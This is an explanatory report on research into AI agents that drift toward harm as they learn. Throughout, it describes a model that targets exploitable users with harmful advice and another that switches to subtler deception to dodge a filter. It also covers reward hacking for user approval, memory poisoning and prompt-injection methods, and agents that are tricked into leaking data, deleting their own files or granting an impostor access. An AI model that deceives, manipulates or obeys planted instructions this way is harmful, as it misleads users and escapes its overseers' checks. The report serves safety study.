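The word "gullible" might have given the model too much help, so the researchers also tried an arbitrary cue. They made the exploitable half of the users fond of red and the rest fond of blue. The model learned to target people who liked red, and it learned faster than before. In another version, the opening messages were identical, and the model could tell users apart only by their replies. It acted harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with the others, so some people got bad advice because the model had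 misjudged them.

Standard tests mostly missed this behaviour. The trained models scored about the same as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and the model trained with 2% exploitable users showed no difference. The benchmarks use general questions that don't contain the cue that triggers the behaviour.

When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Training had never included written reasoning. The written reasoning may not show how a model reaches an answer, but it suggests that reading an agent's explanations would be a weak check.

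### Safety training and filtering sometimes backfired

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into each round, making up as much as 75% of the training data. The harmful therapy behaviour barely fell, but the models scored better on the benchmarks. A developer relying on those tests would therefore have been more confident in a model that was still dangerous.

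The second remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, filter out harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task the model being trained switched to another form of deception. It stopped falsely claiming to have completed bookings, which the filter caught, and instead steered users away from booking, for example with a question about the weather in New York. Such steering is harder to detect because it looks like ordinary conversation. The filter missed much of it, even though the researchers had shown it the hidden tool errors and told it that concealing them counted as deception.

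A stronger model would probably filter better, as GPT-4o-mini is weak by current standards. But a filter changes which behaviour earns the highest reward, so training can still move towards behaviour the filter misses.

The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. The setup was unrealistic because the booking tool always failed and harmful acts went well in the simulation. But the results carried over to Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Conversations of up to ten turns didn't produce significantly more harm than conversations of one or two, though training at that length was unstable.

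### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into a milder version of the problem with real users when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. It had also changed other things, including memory and how recent the data was, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", so they had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI didn't publish a version of the model trained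 without the ratings, which would have shown how much they mattered.

Before release, the offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the offline and A/B results, despite the testers' unease.

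The A/B test was weak evidence because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. Cursor's test seems to have had the same problem. The expert testers judged the model against OpenAI's written principles for its behaviour, so they had a chance of noticing what the ratings couldn't show.

By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If 2% of them were open to harmful encouragement, as in the worked example, that would be 10 million people.

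GPT-4o flattered users broadly, which is partly why they noticed within days. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it had learned to target a vulnerable minority. A model that did so while treating the other 98% of users normally would have drawn far fewer complaints.

### What real users reward

A Meta experiment measured the effect of rewarding a chatbot for one sign of approval, the heart emoji. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which Meta AI chatbot replies would get a heart, then used its predictions as a reward alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested the resulting versions of the chatbot on live users, with at least a million prompts per version.

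The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Its tone became bubblier. It also learned to end conversations, because people often leave a heart when they say goodbye. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in one example the chatbot kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

This is reward hacking with real people, but it is much less alarming than the simulated therapist, probably partly because of the safety reward. Han and colleagues found that hearts and safety tended to conflict, since users rarely reward a refusal even when refusing is right. But the team looked for changes mainly by reading samples and measuring tone, which could easily miss behaviour aimed at a small group. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where some users are likely to be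 vulnerable.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, used an automated classifier to flag potentially harmful conversations among more than 500,000 that Claude users had rated. In these conversations, the assistant might distort a person's beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over personal decisions. All three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation.

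Among users who showed signs of having acted on the advice, approval fell only when they discovered the harm. People who had sent a message the AI drafted and then regretted it gave lower ratings than average. People who had adopted a false belief gave higher ratings than average, and most of them still held the belief.

These findings are observational, so they don't show how the same users would have rated better answers. In a separate sample of ordinary Claude conversations, severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand.

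### A dispute about where sycophancy comes from

Since 2024 many researchers have blamed sycophancy on training with human preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) tested that explanation on three small models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers publish a checkpoint after each stage of training. A model first learns to predict text, then imitates example conversations (supervised fine-tuning), then trains on people's preferences between answers.

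Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. After fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training, on all three benchmarks. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. In OLMo 3, the biggest rise in agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came from a later stage that used automatically checkable rewards.

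This weakens the claim that preferences are the main source, though they may still contribute. Yang and colleagues point out that larger models wrote much of the fine-tuning data, and those models had themselves been through preference training. None of the three learned from live users. The study is about how models become sycophantic in ordinary development, while the experiments with simulated therapists and heart emojis are about what happens when a developer then optimizes heavily for users' approval.

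Who gives the feedback also seems to matter a great deal. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how often people in three collections of human preferences chose the more agreeable of two answers. Their preference for agreement was weak overall, and often strongest where the user was right.

But the collections differed when users made moral or interpersonal claims that were wrong. In Chatbot Arena, a public site where anyone can vote, voters preferred the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, a project that recruited people in five countries to study their values, participants preferred the less agreeable answer slightly more often, by 2.3 points. An agent on the open internet gets its feedback from people much more like the Arena's voters than like these participants.

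### Moloch's Bargain: competing for an audience

Agents that sell or campaign earn their reward when their message beats a competitor's. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated this competition with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real Amazon products, statements for real political candidates, and social media posts about real news stories.

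The audience was 20 characters played by GPT-4o-mini, each with its own biography. Each character read two messages, wrote down its thoughts and chose one. In the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate the message most characters chose, and the researchers discarded the other. In the second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the characters' thoughts. If exaggerated pitches win slightly more often than honest ones, they make up more of the data the model learns from.

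The paper reports gains of 6.3% in sales, 4.9% in votes and 7.5% in engagement. Each figure is the number of percentage points by which the trained model's win rate against the untrained model exceeded 50%, so the best sales model won 56.3% of its contests. The abstract pairs these gains with increases of 14.0% in deceptive marketing, 22.3% in election disinformation and 188.6% in social media disinformation. In the abstract's sales and election pairs, the gain and the harm come from different training runs. The table pairs each gain with the harm from the same run.

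| Run with the largest gain | Win rate above 50% | Harm measured | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales (Llama, simpler method) | 6.3 points | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Elections (Llama, text feedback) | 4.9 points | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Social media (Qwen, text feedback) | 7.5 points | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |

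The 188.6% increase looks enormous because the starting rate was low. Dividing the increase by the starting rate gives (4.79 − 1.66) / 1.66, or about 1.89. In a thousand posts, the number with disinformation would rise from about 17 to about 48. That is a serious increase, but more than 95% of posts still had none. The Meta chatbot's 28% rise in hearts also started from a low rate, going from 1 reply in 1,000 to 1.28.

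Low rates are also noisy. The rise of 0.13 percentage points in the best-selling run is about one more misleading pitch among the 1,024 tested. When El and Zou ran their detector three times on the untrained model, its results varied from 1.76% to 2.54%. The rise is therefore hardly evidence of more deception, but the social media result for Qwen is far too large to be this kind of noise.

Other results were mixed. Llama's social media disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53% with text feedback. When the researchers described the audience by age, income and similar facts instead of with biographies, misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still rose on average, but election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

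The persuasion carried over to people. Human judges preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. The test didn't measure whether people would still prefer a pitch after learning it was false. El and Zou note that real users can look things up and punish fabrication, so training on real feedback might produce less of it. That depends on the claim being easy to check. In one example, the model described a watch case as silicone when the product listing named no material, and a buyer would find out what it was made of only after paying.

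### Would a better reward fix it?

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. This should help when people rate too early. Users who regretted sending a message the AI wrote did rate it badly, and a survey a week later would presumably identify more of them. It helps less when people never find out that they were misled, because someone who still holds a false belief they adopted will also be satisfied a month later.

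Long-term signals are also harder to use. Han and colleagues found that retention, whether users come back, is difficult to predict from individual replies. Users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week, so retention is also related to short-term liking. People may also come back because they depend on the product. An agent rewarded for what someone does months later has more time and more reason to change what that person wants.

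Paid experts have some advantages over users as raters. They can check facts, and the model usually knows nothing about the particular person who will rate it, so it can't adapt to that person's weaknesses. It can still learn tricks that work on raters in general. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model (a model that scores answers as human raters would) trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They had Claude write 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, then used the preference model to pick the best answer to each prompt. This neither raised nor lowered the share of disempowering replies by much, which is better than users' raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would suggest.

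Judge models are cheap enough to read everything an agent does, including tool calls that users never see, but the instructions they follow can reward sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained under rules like these agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test replies, compared with 36.9% under rules that favoured the opposite values. The gap grew steadily over 1,000 training steps. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked the 20 values most likely to show it. When they chose values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

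Shapira and colleagues propose a more direct correction, which is to subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its level before this training. They prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible while meeting that limit. But the penalty only prevents an increase, so if most sycophancy is already present after fine-tuning, as Yang and colleagues found, the level may still be high.

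Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, on messages that called for some disagreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, so developers can get it close to zero, at least for single replies in a test without tools. On average, the rate was highest with users who signalled that they didn't want to hear disagreement, at 34.2%, compared with 14.0% for users who welcomed it.

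Low rates of inappropriate agreement can also rise again after training, even when the model's weights don't change. When the researchers put a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message, much as an agent with memory might, the rate rose in all 14 models. The increase was 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

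## How safe behaviour wears away as an agent learns from its own experience

Learning can also make an agent less careful without a user to please or an attacker to mislead it. Suppose an agent keeps a record of what worked and rereads it before each new task. The record will mostly describe completed tasks, because the agent usually doesn't store a success when it rightly declines one.

Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TAME*, write the usual rule for such a memory roughly as follows:

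M(t+1) = M(t) ∪ {(q, s) : r > δ}

M(t) is the memory after t tasks, q is the latest task, s is the strategy the agent used, r is its score and δ is the pass mark. The agent stores the strategy whenever the score is above the pass mark, regardless of how it got that score, so it can store strategies that skip safety checks.

An agent can also forget safety lessons more readily than other memories. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a note telling the agent not to run users' code outside a sealed-off environment. The note is irrelevant to most everyday tasks, so software that ranks memories by how much they help performance may gradually drop it.

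### Four routes to the same problem

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of drift "misevolution". The researchers looked for it in models that train themselves, in memory, in tools that agents make or adopt, and in workflows, where several model calls pass work to each other. All the tests used benchmarks or simulations. The table gives one result for each of the four, along with the repair the researchers tried.

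| Route | Model | What the test counted | Before | After | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-training | Qwen2.5-7B | Safe answers to harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Refusals to write malware | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools | Qwen3-235B | Refusals to adopt code with hidden malware | No comparison | 7.3% | 69.0% |
| Workflow | Qwen2.5-72B | Refusals to write malware | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

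The self-training result comes from Absolute Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding problems, solves them and learns from whether the code runs correctly. No person gives feedback, and the researchers found nothing harmful in the problems. Safety still fell in all four Qwen2.5 models they tested. The two coding versions went from refusing about a third of malware requests to refusing 0.6% and 5.0%. Safety declined gradually over a run of 200 training steps.

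Shao and colleagues suspect that the pressure to perform is the main cause of the decline in safety. To test this, they trained a coding model to imitate correct solutions instead of rewarding it for finding them. Its rate of safe answers fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after reward training. Both methods train for performance, so the comparison can't show whether that pressure is the cause, but it does show that imitating harmless code can reduce safety more than reward training does.

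In the memory test, a coding agent worked on 50 real software problems over three rounds and wrote down strategies, while its weights stayed the same. With those strategies in its prompt, it refused far fewer malware requests, and its rate of successful malware rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining quarter of its answers were neither refusals nor successes. (The grading scale has separate marks for irrelevant and half-finished code.)

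### The agent that learned to give refunds

Shao and colleagues also simulated a customer-service desk for 100 rounds, with Qwen2.5-72B playing both the customers and the agent. After each round, the software added the customer's rating and comments to the agent's memory. Before replying, the agent could see how often each type of action, such as explaining a policy or giving a refund, had earned a good rating. The researchers gave the agent ten test requests every ten rounds.

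The agent's behaviour was stable at first. Between rounds 50 and 60 it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. At the round-60 check, its rate of unsafe responses had jumped, and the logs showed that it now associated refunds with high ratings.

A table of success rates could easily produce such a jump. Suppose explanations have pleased 30 of 50 customers, and the agent's first refund pleases the customer who receives it. The table would then show 60% for explanations and 100% for refunds. An agent that picks the action with the highest rate would give the next customer a refund too, and the rate for refunds would stay high because most people like getting money back.

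This was a single run with only ten test requests per check. It's also unclear how the customers chose their ratings, because the rating instructions in the paper are for a sales scenario in which the customer rewards only lies.

For more control, the researchers wrote memories by hand for 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. In one case, the memories showed a 99.5% success rate for refunds and 2% for policy explanations. When a customer asked what the exchange policy was, Gemini 2.5 Pro refunded their latest order. In another case, the memories included past users' complaints about needless hospital visits, and the model told someone who had been shot in the chest to rest and breathe steadily.

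In one run of the 40 cases, an automated judge found Gemini 2.5 Pro's response unsafe in 39 and GPT-5's in 14. Without memory, no model gave an unsafe response. Results also varied by subject, with Claude Sonnet 4 unsafe in all ten service cases and none of the ten finance cases. But real records would rarely be as one-sided as those in the cases, and the prompt defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90. The cases show how models respond to a bad memory, but they don't measure how often agents build one.

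### Tools and workflows that outgrow their first job

An agent can save code it wrote for one job and reuse it in another where the code is dangerous. In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, an agent wrote a tool that made two folders identical. It then reused the tool to update a single settings file on a live system, which would have deleted all the other settings files.

Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks, in which the first task invited the agent to make a tool and the second carried a security risk. On average, the agents handled 65.5% of the second tasks unsafely. The researchers didn't compare them with agents that wrote new code for the second task, so the test doesn't show how much of the risk comes from reuse. They suggest scanning each new tool for flaws and having a judge model check it again every time an agent reuses it, but they didn't test this.

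The figures for tools in the table come from a different test, which does involve an attacker. Researchers hid malicious code in popular GitHub projects, then had agents package the projects as tools. Qwen3-235B had the highest refusal rate of the six models, at 7.3%, and a prompt telling it to check for safety raised that rate to 69.0%. Every project was malicious, so the test didn't measure how many clean projects a warned agent would reject.

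A program called AFlow searched over 20 rounds for the workflow, or arrangement of model calls, that scored best on coding problems. The winning workflow generated three answers independently and had the model choose one. Accuracy rose from 81.6% to 93.3%, while the refusal rate for malware requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

Choosing among three answers could explain most of that fall. If each answer has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the model picks a non-refusal whenever there is one, the workflow refuses only when all three answers are refusals. That happens 0.363³ = 4.8% of the time if the answers are independent. Answers to the same request aren't independent, so the close match may be partly luck. Still, an agent could lose most of its refusals this way without the underlying model becoming any less likely to refuse.

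The model also favoured thorough answers when choosing between them. When asked for a program to send spam from hijacked computers, it chose the only one of three answers that actually tried to contact the controlling server; the other two only simulated the contact. Adding an instruction to avoid unsafe answers brought the refusal rate back up to only 13.1%.

### Harmless chores and harmful instructions

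Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, studied memory in more detail, using seven models with fixed weights. The agents stored lessons from harmless tasks they did in a simulated house or on realistic test websites. The researchers then gave the agents harmful instructions.

The main measure was the attack success rate, the share of harmful test instructions that the agent carries out, as judged by GPT-4o. The word "attack" is confusing here because in most of these tests a user just asks for something harmful. The household instructions include lighting a candle and putting it in a cabinet, breaking a window, and throwing an egg. They all count equally, so the rate doesn't measure how serious the harm is.

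With a fixed set of lessons, the rate rose for every model on all three benchmarks. On the household benchmark, it rose from 21.2% to 29.0% for GPT-4o, from 30.1% to 39.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 24.5% to 36.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

Other agents added lessons as they worked, and the researchers tested their safety every 20 steps in the house and every 10 on the web. The attack success rate rose early and then levelled off, and no model returned to its starting level. In a web run of more than 800 steps, Qwen3-32B's rate rose from about 52% to just over 55%. This rise was seen in one model and amounts to only about 20 more successful attacks across 657 test cases. The result suggests that agents don't recover by themselves, but it is weak evidence that they keep getting worse.

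A harmless lesson can contribute to unsafe behaviour, as in the candle example. One of the agent's memories contained a lesson about finding and activating key components, such as lighting. The agent cited this memory as relevant because the candle had to be lit before it went into the cabinet.

Longer prompts can also make models perform worse, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the lessons with the same amount of extra instructions. On a test of harmful browser tasks, GPT-4o's rate of unsafe behaviour was 37% without lessons, 51% with them and 38% with the instructions. The content of the lessons therefore seems to matter, even though each one is harmless. Giving the agent more lessons at a time also raised the rate.

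### Less caution or more skill?

An agent has to be competent to carry out a harmful instruction, so its attack success rate can rise just because it has become better at its job. Zhao and colleagues had people read cases in which the lessons turned a safe response into an unsafe one. On the household test, 38.9% of these changes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 happened mainly because the lessons fixed the format of its output. In those cases, the model had looked safe before because its plans didn't work. On the browser test, formatting explained at most 17.4% of the changes for any model.

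Shao and colleagues' coding agent also improved at ordinary work, solving 60% of the 50 software problems, up from 46%. But better skills can't explain why it refused fewer malware requests, because refusing a request is different from trying and failing.

Agents that learn only from harmless tasks may still be fairly safe when they do other harmless tasks. In *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents saved skills from a series of tasks and were then given new, harmless ones. They caused harm in 13.1% of the new tasks on average if the earlier tasks included malicious ones, and in 1.5% if all the earlier tasks were harmless.

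Together, these studies suggest that harmless experience mostly makes an agent more willing to follow a bad instruction, and only rarely makes it cause harm unprompted. The refund agent is an exception, because its customers had ordinary questions and complaints. Even without unprompted harm, greater willingness to follow bad instructions is a serious problem for an agent that takes requests from strangers.

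Many of the models in these studies are small, and nearly all are now old. Cheng and colleagues tested the more recent GPT-5.2 with a standard memory system and measured how often it met standards such as safety, privacy and truthfulness. After it had learned from harmless tasks, its score fell from 75.8% to 58.1% on tool use but only from 84.6% to 84.4% on code. Some other combinations of model and memory system improved on science questions.

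### Repairs recover part of the loss

Shao and colleagues retrained the self-trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 examples of safe behaviour, which recovered 3.25 of the 4.5 percentage points it had lost. This retraining required outside data, extra computing and human supervision, which makes a model that trains itself less appealing.

The attempted fix for memory was to tell the agent that its memories were "for reference only" and that it must decide for itself. This barely affected performance, and the coding agent still solved 60% of its problems. But its refusal rate for malware requests, which had dropped 45 points, rose by only 12.5. In the hand-written cases, the average rate of unsafe responses fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

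Cheng and colleagues attached a warning to each memory about the risks of reusing it, and also scored memories by how much they had contributed to each result. With this system, GPT-5.2's tool-use score fell only from 76.2% to 72.8%. The warnings may not have helped much. In a test on science questions, removing only the warnings lowered the score from 80.9% to 80.2% after the first set of tasks and didn't change it after the second.

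A separate safety filter had a bigger effect but also reduced performance more. With Qwen3-32B and the standard memory system, it raised the final score on code from 39.5% to 76.9%, but accuracy on one set of science questions fell from 87.5% to 75.0%. Zhao and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they stored examples of the agent refusing harmful tasks. The examples held down the attack success rate, but the agent completed fewer harmless tasks.

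The most promising fix comes from Mao and colleagues, though they tested it on skills learned partly from malicious tasks. A model reads each new skill and deletes the unsafe steps, and the software retires skills that later lead to harm. In OpenClaw agents, this cut harm in new tasks from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the agents also completed fewer tasks, 40.7% instead of 53.3%. A gentler version accepts an edit only if the skill still works on a few harmless tasks. With that version, harm was 5.3% and the agents completed 52.0% of tasks.

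A repaired agent that keeps learning could become unsafe again. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on whether repairs last once learning resumes, or whether they extend to notes and skills that the agent has already derived from a bad note or skill.

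## How hostile users and other agents mislead a learning agent

An agent can drift by accident, but people can also mislead it on purpose by tricking it once, planting something in its memory, or giving false ratings to the company that trains its model. These attacks differ in how many people they affect and how long their effects last.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely says the user prefers to have invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might obey the email and leak one invoice. This is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions in text it was meant to read only as data. The email stops affecting the agent when the session ends, but the leak can't be undone.

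An agent with memory might save the false preference and forward every later invoice too. This is called memory poisoning, and it affects the agent's owner, or every owner whose agent shares the memory. It lasts until someone deletes the saved preference and everything the agent has derived from it.

Feedback poisoning can affect the most people, because training on dishonest ratings changes the checkpoint that everyone uses. The change lasts until the developer notices it and retrains the model or rolls it back.

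### What Tay learned and what it only repeated

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked like a teenager, on Twitter and two messaging apps on 23 March 2016. According to CNN, the company said it had "prepared for many types of abuses", and a similar Microsoft chatbot already had 40 million users in China without trouble. Within hours, someone on the message board 4chan posted a link to Tay and urged others to send it racist, misogynistic and antisemitic messages, according to an account in the AI Incident Database. Tay was soon praising Hitler. Microsoft took it offline the next day, after more than 96,000 tweets, and apologised.

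Much of what Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted on Twitter involved no learning, although people often say it learned racism there. Its "repeat after me" feature copied whatever a user typed, and The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) found that many of the worst tweets were such copies. Users also tricked Tay into agreeing with hateful statements, which affected those conversations but didn't necessarily change later ones.

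The best-known possible example of Tay learning from users is its reply when someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay said that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Nobody had told Tay to say this, and the AI Incident Database account treats the reply as language picked up from the trolls. But it could equally have come from the data Microsoft used to build Tay. Smerity shows in *TayAndYou* that one witty reply duplicated a response from a month earlier, and argues that most of the replies that drew attention were near-copies of older text. If so, Tay may not have learned from its conversations at all.

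To tell whether the attack retrained Tay, someone would have to compare its answers to the same neutral questions before and after. The Verge's examples don't show a steady change, since Tay called feminism a "cult" and also wrote "i love feminism now" within 15 hours. Tay is therefore weak evidence that strangers can retrain a chatbot in a day, though it is better evidence that a company can prepare for abuse and still miss a very simple kind.

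### A few hundred dishonest ratings

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025) tested feedback poisoning on small open models with simulated ratings. The attacker had no special access and could choose only what to ask and how to rate the answer. The attacker phrased requests so that the model sometimes gave a false answer, then rated the false answers up and the correct ones down. The model had to give both kinds of answer because ratings could not reinforce a false answer it never gave and would change little if it always gave one.

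The training data in the main tests contained 200 poisoned examples and 1,800 ordinary ones. The model chose a false statement about an invented animal over the correct one 5% of the time before training and 51% of the time afterwards, or 65% if the attacker's requests had included the question later users would ask. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the attack.

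Feedback from honest users did little to weaken the attack. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is because ordinary ratings are mostly about other subjects and don't counteract the false claim. If nobody else is rating answers about an obscure subject, one attacker supplies all the feedback on it, however many users the product has.

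The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer instead of choosing between two. With the usual amounts of poisoned data, it didn't repeat the invented facts or false news. In a preliminary test where 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, it repeated them in 16% of answers. Insecure code was easier to teach, and the model wrote it in 60% of open-ended coding answers after the standard 200 poisoned examples. The model could already write both the safe and the unsafe versions of the code, so training only had to make the unsafe one more likely.

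Hillel and colleagues tried another common training method, direct preference optimization, and reported rates of only 11% for multiple-choice answers and 5% for open-ended ones. They describe these effects as comparable to the others, but the effects look considerably weaker. They also couldn't test the filters that commercial developers use. The results show that dishonest ratings can alter a model for everyone, but not how easily someone could do this to a large commercial product.

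### Planted memories can stay quiet

Attacks on an agent's memory do not require a training run. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that one widely cited early attack planted its text more than 95% of the time, but in largely idealised conditions.

*MemoryDojo* is a more demanding test. Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked through series of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The researchers added hostile text to a single tool result, usually in the first task. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent later did what the attacker wanted at least once. In the tuned version, another model had rewritten the hostile text to suit each memory system.

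| Memory system | Plain text | Tuned text | Memory already full of harmless conversations | Recall questions answered correctly in the full-memory test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 46% | 71% | 31% | 77% |
| Graphiti | 25% | 30% | 13% | 70% |
| Letta | 17% | 51% | 0% | 65% |
| Mem0 | 15% | 40% | 22% | 64% |
| Memora | 39% | 67% | 45% | 75% |

The full-memory test also mixed different kinds of task, so its results can't be compared directly with those in the first two columns. But a full memory did reduce the effect when the tasks were the same, because the poisoned note competed with about 50 earlier conversations. The 45% for Memora is the share of long runs in which the attack succeeded at least once, and the agent followed the planted instruction in only 5.3% of its later tasks.

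An agent can store an instruction without obeying it. With plain text, the agents obeyed immediately in 21% to 25% of runs, but four of the five memory systems stored at least part of the text in nearly every run. With tuned text and the Graphiti memory system, the agent obeyed immediately in 4% of runs and later in 30%. An owner who saw the agent ignore a suspicious email could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the attack had failed.

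The text can also spread to new memories, because an agent that acts on a bad note may record what it did. With tuned text in A-MEM, 63% of the later sessions in which poison resurfaced included one of these new memories. Deleting only the original note would have left them in place.

*Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested real assistants and planted the intended false memory in 24 of 25 attempts on both ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Planting a memory is easier than getting an assistant to act on it. In a separate test of agents' actions, the whole attack succeeded 3% to 66% of the time, depending on the model, when the user's request was close to the attacker's goal, and at most 5% of the time when the request was unrelated. Someone who checks the agent with ordinary questions would therefore probably see nothing wrong.

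### Two weeks of trying to break six agents

In February 2026, researchers at Northeastern University and elsewhere gave twenty AI researchers access to six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and encouraged them to find weaknesses (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, *Agents of Chaos*, 2026). Each agent could run system commands on its own virtual machine, which had 20 GB of storage, and could use email and the chat service Discord. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus. Their weights stayed fixed, but they could rewrite their memory and operating instructions.

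The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches, some of which were one-time tricks. An agent called Ash gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, then the text of nine that had nothing to do with that person. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to disclose a Social Security number that appeared in an email but revealed it when asked for the whole message. (The owner and the number were fictional.) Ash also agreed to protect a stranger's secret. It had no tool to delete a single email, so it wiped its own email setup, but the email was still in the owner's online mailbox.

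Three attacks on Ash changed what it stored and show how unclear it was about whom to obey.

In one case, a researcher took the display name of Chris, the owner of an agent called Ash. In their existing channel, Ash noticed the mismatch because the account's user ID hadn't changed. In a new private channel, Ash had no record of the earlier exchange and accepted the name. It then deleted its memory and configuration files, changed its name, and gave the impostor administrative access. After the two weeks, another researcher used the same trick to get Ash to email an invented accusation about a named person to everyone on its contact list.

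Another researcher, Alex, complained with good reason that Ash had published the names of six researchers without asking them. Ash apologised and offered to remove Alex's name, but Alex rejected that and each later offer as inadequate. Ash then erased all the researchers' names from its memory files, showed Alex what it had removed, and agreed to leave the server. It refused to show Alex the full memory file, and it offered to delete the file but later refused to do so. After more than an hour, Chris told Ash that the server was Ash's own, and Ash immediately agreed to stay. A complaint is useful feedback, but Ash had no way to judge when it had done enough or whether Alex was entitled to ask for more.

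The third attack took longer to set up. A researcher called Negev persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but Negev could still edit it. Negev then added "holidays" with special rules and a list of banned members. When reminded to check the constitution, Ash tried to make other agents shut down, and it later removed researchers from the server. Anyone inspecting Ash's memory would have found the same link throughout, even though the instructions in the document kept changing.

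Shapira and colleagues argue that such agents lack a reliable understanding of whom they serve and what they owe to everyone else. They tend to satisfy whoever is speaking most urgently, recently or coercively. All three cases fit this pattern, but they involved the same agent running on Kimi K2.5, and the study wasn't designed to compare models or estimate how often attacks succeed.

### The attacks that failed

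*Agents of Chaos* also reports five cases in which agents resisted. One agent refused to broadcast hidden instructions to other agents, whether they were in encoded text or in an image. It also rejected more than 14 variations of a message with fake administrator tags. An agent refused to forge an email's sender, even when told it was a harmless exercise. Jarvis, which had already leaked the bank details, refused to alter them in the stored emails.

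The two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, received an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner, Andy, and said an impostor had taken over his accounts. Both correctly refused to believe it. But they checked by asking whoever was using the Discord account that the email said was stolen, and a thief would have given the same answer. They also treated each other's agreement as confirmation, although both were relying on that account.

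The remaining case is the most encouraging example of learning in the study. A researcher separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira complied. The two later discussed the requests on Discord without being asked to. Doug warned that the researcher was using the same approach on both of them, and Mira said it would stop complying with her requests about files.

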